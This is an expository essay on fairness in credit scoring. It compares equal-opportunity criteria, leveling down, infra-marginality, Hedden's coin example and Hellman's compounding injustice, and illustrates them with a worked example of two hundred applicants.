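Ying and Du compared three policies. A fairness-first policy removed almost all of the performance gap between complete and sparse files, a balanced policy removed about 49%, and an accuracy-first policy removed about 31%. The fairness-first policy was also the most profitable. Ying attributes this to its approval of creditworthy people whom the models had rejected for lack of information.

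This cannot happen if the scores are accurate for every kind of file and the lender already uses its most profitable single cutoff. Lending to anyone below that cutoff would then be expected to lose money, however sparse their file. The extra profit suggests that the models underestimated some applicants' chances of repaying, or that the original cutoff was not the most profitable one. Separate cutoffs can correct such mistakes at no cost to the lender, but using them to narrow a gap that remains when the scores and the cutoff are right would be expected to cost the lender money.

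### When equal treatment lowers approvals

A lender can equalize TPRs by approving fewer people, which critics call *leveling down*, so requiring equal TPRs does not guarantee that creditworthy people in L get more loans. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, work out when leveling down happens for a decision-maker that knows everyone's chance of success given the available inputs and minimizes its losses while keeping the gap within a limit. Their results depend on whether the decision-maker can use the group label in each decision.

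A lender that must limit the gap in true positive rates (TPRs) and can set separate cutoffs does best by raising the cutoff for the advantaged group and lowering it for the other. The advantaged group's TPR then falls or stays the same, and the disadvantaged group's rises or stays the same. A tighter limit strengthens both effects. The share of approved applicants who repay (the positive predictive value, or PPV) moves the opposite way, rising for the advantaged group and falling for the disadvantaged group.

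If the lender may not use the label, it can still choose a formula that treats some combinations of inputs more leniently than others. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that someone with inputs *x* will repay and *c* the ordinary cutoff. The best blind rule approves people for whom

*p*(*x*) > *c* + λ*v*(*x*).

Here *v*(*x*) is positive if the inputs are more common among creditworthy people in H than among those in L, and negative if less common. When H is the advantaged group, λ is a positive number just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. The rule is therefore stricter toward people whose inputs are typical of H and more lenient toward those whose inputs are typical of L.

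However, some people in L have inputs typical of H, and the stricter standard applies to them too. Yang and colleagues call people who resemble the other group *masked* candidates. Among the imaginary applicants, a score of 0.8 is more typical of creditworthy people in H, but 16 of the 41 creditworthy people in L also have it.

A lender will narrow the gap in whatever way loses it the least profit per percentage point. Suppose *k* = 2 and the lender sees only the original scores, so it approves the 70 people with a score of 0.8. Rejecting some of them at random loses about 1 unit of profit for each percentage point by which the gap narrows. Approving people with a score of 0.5 loses about 2.7 units per point, and approving people with a score of 0.2 loses about 5.6. The lender will therefore reject some people with the top score, which lowers the TPR in both groups.

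The comparison reverses for a lender with *k* = ½, which approves everyone with a score of 0.5 or 0.8. This lender loses about 0.8 units for each point by approving people with a score of 0.2, and 1.7 by rejecting people with a score of 0.8. It therefore approves more people, and both TPRs rise.

| Lender and rule | TPR in H | TPR in L | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2, single cutoff | 68% | 39% | 28 |
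| *k* = 2, separate cutoffs, equal TPRs | 39% | 39% | 19.5 |
| *k* = 2, blind rule, gap halved | 34% | 20% | 14 |
| *k* = ½, single cutoff | 93% | 76% | 64 |
| *k* = ½, separate cutoffs, equal TPRs | 76% | 76% | 58.8 |
| *k* = ½, blind rule, gap halved | 97% | 88% | 57 |

With separate cutoffs, both lenders find it cheapest to lower H's TPR to L's level, which helps nobody in L. If *k* were 1.5, raising L's rate to 68% would be cheapest. These responses are all-or-nothing because there are only three scores. With a smooth range of scores, both cutoffs move and the rates meet in between, as they did in the survey.

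Halving the gap with the blind rules costs the lender more than closing it with separate cutoffs. For the strict lender, the cheapest blind rule that closes the gap completely is to reject everyone, because all the others lose money.

Yang and colleagues prove that both groups' TPRs fall or stay the same if every change involving inputs typical of H costs less per point of the gap than every change involving inputs typical of L. Both rise or stay the same if the order is reversed. These conditions are demanding but not necessary. For both rates to fall in this way, the lender must initially approve nobody whose inputs are typical of L, as with the strict lender in the example, but both rates can also move together in less extreme cases. When neither condition holds, tightening the limit may raise a group's TPR at first and lower it later, or the reverse.

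US credit law bars lenders from using race or sex, so a rule that narrows the gap between such groups would normally have to be group-blind. Such a rule could leave creditworthy members of the disadvantaged group with fewer loans than before. A lender can check for this before adopting the rule by estimating each group's true positive rate as well as the difference between them, if it can determine who belongs to which group.

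## Whether the gap is unfair to creditworthy applicants

Closing the gap usually means that the lender loses profit or pays for data, or that some creditworthy people in H miss out on loans they would otherwise get. Whether anyone ought to bear these burdens depends partly on whether the lender wrongs the creditworthy people in L whom it turns away.

### The argument for equal opportunity

The argument that it does wrong them has three premises:

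1. **Equal claims.** People who would repay have equal claims to a loan, whichever group they belong to.
2. **Equal chances.** A lender that cannot satisfy every equal claim treats them fairly only if claimants in each group have the same chance of a loan.
3. **Unequal rates.** With a group-blind score and a single cutoff, creditworthy people in L have a lower chance than those in H.

If all three premises are true, the lender treats creditworthy people in L unfairly. The survey data support the premise that rates differ between the two education groups. Among the two hundred imaginary applicants, a lender with a cutoff of 0.8 approves 39% of creditworthy people in L and 68% of those in H.

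The other premises fit the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which Castro explains in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?*. A reason to give someone a good is a claim, in Broome's sense, if the reason rests on a duty owed to that person. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients equally need the same kidney, the hospital can't do this, but it can give them equal chances by holding a lottery.

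Holm's *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) applies the theory to predictions. In Holm's view, people who favor different statistical criteria agree about what fairness is but disagree about what gives someone a claim. Supporters of equal true positive rates (TPRs) would give a claim to everyone who will actually repay, while supporters of equal positive predictive values would give one to everyone the lender predicts will repay. According to Castro and Loi's *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Holm thinks claims rest on actual outcomes. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* defends the related principle that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same prospects.

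In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro first criticize the demand for equal approval rates. A lender could meet it by approving creditworthy people in one group and uncreditworthy people in the other, which could easily happen if it had little data on the second group. When base rates differ, the demand would also prevent a lender with perfect foresight from approving exactly the creditworthy applicants, which equal opportunity allows. Better predictions make equal opportunity easier to achieve, but a lender could also achieve it carelessly, by approving 68% of L at random to match H's TPR of 68%.

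Their other argument is about who bears the consequences of uncertainty. With a single cutoff of 0.8, the lender denies loans to 25 creditworthy people in L because it can't tell that they would repay. If the lender has to equalize the TPRs, it bears more of the consequences itself, and it can reduce them by collecting data that predict repayment better. A regulator could accept this argument about incentives without believing that unequal rates wrong anybody.

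### What gives someone a claim to a loan

The lender cannot tell which of the 30 people in L with a score of 0.5 would repay. If claims to a loan depend on the evidence, those 30 people and the 30 in H with the same score all have equal claims, and the lender treats them alike. On this view, someone with a score of 0.2 who would repay has a weaker claim than someone with a score of 0.8, so the premise that all creditworthy applicants have equal claims is false.

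One reply is that a procedure can be unfair because of results nobody could have foreseen. An innocent defendant has a claim to be acquitted even if the evidence points to guilt. If courts convicted innocent members of one group more often than innocent members of another, those in the first group would have a complaint about the procedure, even if the juries were blameless. Similarly, a lender could act reasonably on its evidence and still run an unfair process.

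The evidence-based view is also harder to defend when a lender chooses to collect little evidence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that estimates risk from applicants' neighborhoods and ignores their incomes and credit histories. If people in the same neighborhood default at the same rate whatever their race, the bank's scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to deny loans to creditworthy minority applicants in high-risk neighborhoods. If applicants' claims depended only on the evidence the bank had collected, these applicants would have no grounds for complaint. It is more plausible that the bank should have looked at their incomes, because income affects whether they would repay.

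A defendant is guilty or innocent before the trial begins, but whether a loan applicant repays can depend on what happens after the lender decides. Suppose two people with the same job, savings and habits each take out a loan, and one is later laid off and defaults. It would be odd to say that the other had a stronger claim to the loan all along. It is more defensible to base an applicant's claim on their actual chance of repaying at the time of the decision, which depends partly on things the lender can't see, such as thrift.

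How much of the gap is unfair to creditworthy applicants depends on how closely the score matches each person's actual chance of repaying. Here, people are qualified if that chance is at least 0.8, the cutoff. If everyone's score equals their actual chance, the lender approves every qualified person in both groups, and the TPR gap of 29 percentage points comes entirely from people who had a chance below 0.8 but repaid anyway. But if, in each group, half of the 30 people with a score of 0.5 really have an 80% chance of repaying and the other half have a 20% chance, there are 65 qualified people in H and 35 in L. The lender approves 50 of those in H (77%) and 20 of those in L (57%), a gap of 20 points among qualified people.

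Among people who would repay, some may have a stronger claim to a loan than others, since some would repay comfortably and others would barely manage. In Castro's example of therapy vouchers, people who would go on to commit more crimes have a greater need and so a stronger claim. If claims to a loan grow with the ability to repay, people with equal ability should have equal chances, but a group with more borderline members could fairly have a lower true positive rate. In Reich's normal model with a cutoff of 0, this would justify five of the gap's 30 percentage points, but not the other 25.

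A private lender also may not owe anyone a loan. Broome's examples of claims are needs, general rights and debts of gratitude. A rejected applicant can usually try another lender, too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by Creel and Hellman that a mistaken exclusion becomes a moral concern when it is systemic, for example because every lender uses the same tool. Many lenders use similar scores from the same credit files, so a creditworthy person with an unimpressive file may be rejected everywhere. That person has a better case against the credit market as a whole, or the government that regulates it, than against one bank.

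### Group rates and individual chances

Castro and Loi accept that equal claims may call for equal chances, but deny that equal error rates provide them. Most scoring systems always give the same result for the same inputs. With a cutoff of 0.8, someone who scores 0.5 has no chance of a loan, and someone who scores 0.8 is certain to get one. In L, 16 of the 41 creditworthy people are certain to get a loan and the other 25 have no chance, so the TPR of 39% is not any individual's chance. Equalizing the rates would change how many people are in each position, but would not give everyone the same chance.

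Equal rates for broad groups can also hide differences within them. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy Black men and white women, but only 40% of creditworthy Black women and white men. If the four groups are equally large, the TPR is 60% for men, women, Black people and white people.

Castro and Loi suggest a possible repair, though they think it needs much more work. A TPR might describe the chance of a "statistical individual", such as a man who will repay. If a person knew only that they belonged to L and would repay, their chance of getting a loan at a cutoff of 0.8 would be 39%. But a defender of equal opportunity would have to explain why fairness depends on this chance rather than on an actual applicant's chance.

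Castro instead proposes asking what would have happened if an irrelevant fact about a person had been different. A kidney lottery can be fair even if physics fixes the result in advance, as long as the losers would still have lost if they had had friends at the hospital. For credit, the test is whether a rejected person in L would have received a loan if they had studied beyond high school.

The answer depends on what else changes. If only the education label were different, the person would have the same score, because a group-blind score does not use the label. But if they had stayed in school longer, they might have earned more and passed the cutoff. The version of the test that Castro discusses includes such indirect effects, such as how race or gender affects the college grades and test scores that a law school uses to choose students. A lender could reply that the higher income would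 have made the person more likely to repay, so education would have made a legitimate difference. The test therefore does not settle the dispute unless we first decide whether the effect of schooling on income should count against the lender.

### Treating equal risks alike

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel object that, under the equal-chances premise, a lender can be unfair even if it treats everyone of equal risk alike. They call this the problem of *infra-marginality*. A cutoff determines how a lender treats people at the margin, but error rates also depend on how many people are far above or below the cutoff.

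In the example, a creditworthy person in L gets the same decision as one in H with the same score. The TPRs differ only because creditworthy people in L are less likely to have the top score. If the lender lowered L's cutoff from 0.8 to 0.5, it would lend to 30 people in L who score 0.5 but still refuse 30 people in H with the same risk.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) measures this kind of unequal treatment as the share of decisions that differ from those of a single cutoff on actual risk. If the scores equal actual risk, lowering L's cutoff changes 30 of the 200 decisions, or 15%. In the paper's experiments, classifiers usually departed further from a single cutoff when the researchers put more weight on equality between groups. However, the experiments tested equal approval rates and equal shares of mistaken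 approvals, not equal TPRs.

Infra-marginality can also make a lender look biased in the wrong direction. The LessWrong post *appearing unfair in the wrong direction* contrasts fairness from the inside (how a candidate's qualifications affect their chances) with fairness from the outside (the pool of people selected). With a cutoff of 0.5 in the example, 38% of borrowers in L default, compared with 31% in H, so an outsider might conclude that the lender is too generous to L. But the lender also rejects 24% of creditworthy people in L and only 7% of those in H, so the same decisions look harsh to a creditworthy member of L.

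The objection shows that unequal TPRs do not prove that a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, but it does not show that they are fair, because which applicants count as equally risky depends on the lender's data. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that a developer who leaves out important predictors can produce much the same effect as the bank that judged people by neighborhood. Better data reveal different risks among people who shared a score, and a lender with perfect information would lend to everyone who would repay. Biswas and colleagues also note that actual risk is often unknown in lending.

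Applicants with equal risk may not warrant equal treatment if mistakes harm some of them more than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness but thinks that cutoffs should differ when errors do more harm to one group. A rejection might do more harm to someone without savings, which would be a reason to lower the cutoff for a poorer group even if its TPR already matched that of other groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

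### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further, arguing that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves even when base rates are equal. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he imagines that each person is randomly given a coin and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

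Suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of heads people | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| TPR | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| FPR | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| PPV | 9/12 | 6/10 |
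| NPV | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The rooms differ on every measure listed below the base rate. They also differ in the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate (3 in A, 1 in B) and in the number of predicted heads per actual head (1.2 in A, 1 in B). Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm meets only calibration within groups. But it uses the best possible evidence, ignores which room each person is in, and makes the best predictions anyone could make. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, so none of the other ten criteria can be necessary for fairness.

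Calibration holds in the example, and Hedden finds it plausible as a requirement of fairness. If the same score corresponded to different chances of the outcome in different groups, using it would seem to treat people differently by group. But Hedden says only that calibration is "perhaps" necessary, and probably not sufficient. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of some other unfairness.

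Hedden admits that the rooms are not like real social groups. Nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and the room does not affect anyone's coin. Groups with equal base rates would also rarely have such different risks in practice. Hedden replies that one case can show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. Hedden also thinks the argument works without coins if real borrowers are randomly assigned to the two rooms. Some of them may be poor because of injustice, but a calibrated credit score would not be unfair to them because of their room.

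Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints, in a reply that Hertweck (2023) summarizes in *People are not coins*. One important difference is whether more evidence could improve the prediction. A coin's label gives that coin's true chance of landing heads, so further investigation could not improve on it. A credit score of 0.5 gives the repayment rate among people who look alike in the lender's records, some of whom may be much safer than others. A person in room B whose coin landed heads was unlucky, but a thrifty borrower with a low score might have got a loan if the lender had asked for more information.

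A defender of equal error rates can therefore accept Hedden's verdict about the coins and revise the criterion, so that people qualify for a prediction of heads if their coin is more likely to land heads than tails, however it actually lands. The algorithm then predicts heads for exactly the qualified people, so its error rates are zero in both rooms. But a lender with incomplete data about its applicants can still violate the revised criterion, as in the earlier example where it approved 77% of qualified people in H and 57% in L.

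Other critics think Hedden leaves out what matters about real groups. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Grant argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have trouble showing that they differ from their group. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". This fits creditworthy people in L well if they have low incomes and few assets but are careful with money.

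The encyclopedia also describes the view of Lazar and Stone, who object to a model that is less accurate for a disadvantaged group if its developer could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for others. Their objection would not apply to the score in the example of two hundred applicants, which is equally accurate for both groups even though their TPRs are 29 points apart. It might apply to many real credit scores, which are less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers. Blattner and Nelson found that better modeling alone did little for those borrowers, so making their scores more accurate would probably require better records.

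Calibration also has critics. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. The encyclopedia also reports Hu's argument that an imperfect score cannot be calibrated for every possible group. A given score may mean the same thing for less-educated and more-educated people but not for renters and homeowners. If calibration matters only for some groups, Hedden too must explain which ones.

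### Grounds for suspicion

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman 2020) takes a position between Hedden's and the argument for equal opportunity. Hellman thinks that calibration and equal predictive values mainly concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns what to do. What to do depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on the evidence. For example, a doctor may be almost certain that a baby does not have rabies and still be right to treat it, because untreated rabies is fatal.

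Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If a decision-maker gives the two kinds of mistake the same relative weight in every group, one might expect this ratio to be the same across groups. In the example, at a cutoff of 0.8, the ratio is 0.76 in H and 0.11 in L. At a cutoff of 0.5, it is 9.0 in H and 1.3 in L. These differences make it look as though the lender were much more worried about mistaken approvals in L than in H.

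Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. Under the same standard of proof, courts should free a far larger share of those arrested if the police arrest the first 100 people they see than if they arrest only people against whom they have strong evidence. Likewise, the lender's ratio differs between H and L because the groups' risks differ, not because the lender weighs mistakes differently. Hellman therefore thinks an unequal ratio is not unfair in itself but is a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate, especially if the group has suffered mistreatment in the past.

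An investigation should check whether the data are wrong in a way that disadvantages one group, as when arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol. In lending, one might check whether credit files record less-educated people's missed payments more completely than their on-time ones. The investigation should also consider whether the data are accurate but reflect an earlier injustice, which the decision-maker would carry forward by relying on them. Hellman calls this *compounding injustice*.

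Better data can be expensive, and Hellman argues that unequal error ratios are an additional reason to pay for them. In the earlier example, it was worth a lender with *k* = 2 paying up to a fifth of the profit on a good loan for data on each of the 30 people in L with a score of 0.5. A lender that accepted Hellman's argument might pay somewhat more. Hellman doubts, however, that people have a general right to the most accurate test available. A well-prepared student may lose out because an exam fails to separate good students from weaker ones, but that alone does not make the exam unfair between groups.

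A duty to gather better data is also different from a duty to close the gap. More accurate scores can lower the TPR in L when the cutoff is lenient, and can widen the gap when the lender learns more about everyone. If a careful investigation found no bias in the data and no injustice behind the difference in repayment, Hellman's reasons for suspicion would largely disappear, but creditworthy people in L would still be less likely to get loans. Someone who accepts the equal-claims and equal-chances premises would still call that unfair.

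Hellman also favors using protected traits to improve accuracy, for example by letting an algorithm learn that unstable housing predicts reoffending for white people but not for Black people. A lender could similarly use education by fitting a separate formula for each group, as Reich did for affirmative information. The new formula for L might still lower some members' scores.

### Whether education is a group that matters

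For any imperfect score, people can be divided into groups with unequal TPRs. The most extreme division is between people above the cutoff, whose TPR is 100%, and people below it, whose TPR is zero. If every such difference were unfair, only perfect prediction could be fair. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, therefore discusses why differences between groups should concern us and which groups should.

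It is not obvious that a gap between education groups is unfair, because credit law does not protect education level and people have some control over how long they study. The less-educated group includes people who left school for a well-paid trade and people who left because their family needed the money or the local school was bad. Those who chose a trade may have little to complain about as members of this group, but the lender's score cannot separate them from the others.

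Courts have treated educational requirements as unfair when they excluded a group defined by something other than education. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an employer required a high school diploma for promotion, which kept out many Black workers. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the requirement was unlawful because it had little to do with job performance. A defender of Reich's hypothetical lender could point out that assets, debt and income are related to repayment, and that the court would have allowed the diploma rule if the job had required it.

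One of Hellman's examples of compounding injustice concerns education. Suppose low educational attainment predicts reoffending, and Black people leave school early more often because their schools were worse. An algorithm that uses attainment would then treat them worse now because others treated them unfairly before. A credit score based on income could do the same without using education, if bad schools lead to low pay. The injustice gives the lender a reason not to rely on income, although other reasons, such as avoiding defaults, may outweigh it.

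The argument from compounding injustice applies to more people than the argument for equal opportunity. At a cutoff of 0.8, the lender rejects 80 people in L, of whom 25 would repay. If bad schooling lowered everyone's income, the other 55 suffered the same injustice, which may even be why they would default. Equalizing the TPRs would help them only by accident, and a loan they could not repay might leave them worse off. Compounding injustice is therefore a better argument for improving schools or incomes than for equalizing TPRs.

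Whether the causes of lower repayment matter to a creditworthy person's complaint depends on the basis of that complaint. Suppose people in L repaid less often only because they were younger on average and had not yet saved much. The gap would then compound no injustice, but it would be just as unfair as before if everyone who would repay has an equal claim. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) argues that the fairness of a distribution depends on both the causes of inequality and the moral claims of the people affected.

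Error rates can't reveal those causes. Hardt, Price and Srebro call their criterion *oblivious* because it uses only the outcomes, the decisions and the groups. They prove in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that situations with different causes, which people might judge differently, can produce identical statistics. A TPR of 39% in L could come from biased records, unjust schooling or the applicants' youth.

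If injustice outside the lender's control causes the gap, Hedden thinks it may be better to address that injustice directly. He compares the situation to a fee for driving in a city at rush hour, which takes a larger share of poor people's incomes. Charging everyone and cutting taxes for low earners would be better than exempting poor drivers, because it would reduce both traffic and inequality. Similarly, a government could improve schools or support incomes and let lenders predict repayment as accurately as they can. Hedden accepts that such policies may be politically impossible, and that changing the algorithm or using different cutoffs may then be justified.

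### The score and the system around it

Some critics think the debate focuses too much on statistics. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes moving from "formal" to "substantive" algorithmic fairness, because conflicts between mathematical definitions otherwise seem to limit what reformers can achieve. In an earlier paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green and Hu warned that calling such a conflict an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". A lender taking a substantive approach might start with why some people have so few assets and how a rejection affects them.

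*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, not of an algorithm's statistics. When judges in Kentucky began using risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Focusing on equal error rates can also distract from larger objections. Even if COMPAS had been wrong equally often about Black and white defendants, it could still be wrong to detain people for crimes they have not committed.

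Narayanan worries that organizations fix statistical disparities but resist giving people explanations and appeals, which are expensive because they require staff. Appeals could help creditworthy people in L directly. Someone with a low score might show a lender years of rent receipts, which would also give the lender better data. But appeals would help only people who knew about them and had the time and documents to use them.

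Narayanan thinks democratic politics should settle how far a company should go to offset past injustice. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighborhoods it said it had chosen for efficiency. Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in them. Researchers can define a fairness criterion to support almost any answer about how large a disparity is acceptable, but Narayanan thinks the public will resist a criterion it has not accepted. In lending, this would mean that voters and legislators, not the developers of credit scores, should decide how much banks must do about the effects of unequal schooling.

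The best answer to Narayanan is that a true positive rate can describe what a lending system does to people, not only how a score performs. On the platform that Coots and colleagues studied, software approved loans with no human involvement, so a gap in true positive rates at the cutoff would also have been a gap in actual loans. Where underwriters review borderline cases or applicants can appeal, a regulator can ask what share of creditworthy applicants in each group end up with a loan after any review or appeal. As usual, it would be hard to find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

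Narayanan considers equal error rates meaningful only as a diagnostic that may reveal discrimination in the wider system, not as a constraint to satisfy. This view is close to Hellman's, and it makes "category error" seem too strong, since a statistic that can help reveal unfairness must be related to unfairness. The remaining disagreement is about what to do after finding a gap. A bank can't improve the schools its applicants attended, but it can collect better data, hear appeals or change its cutoffs.
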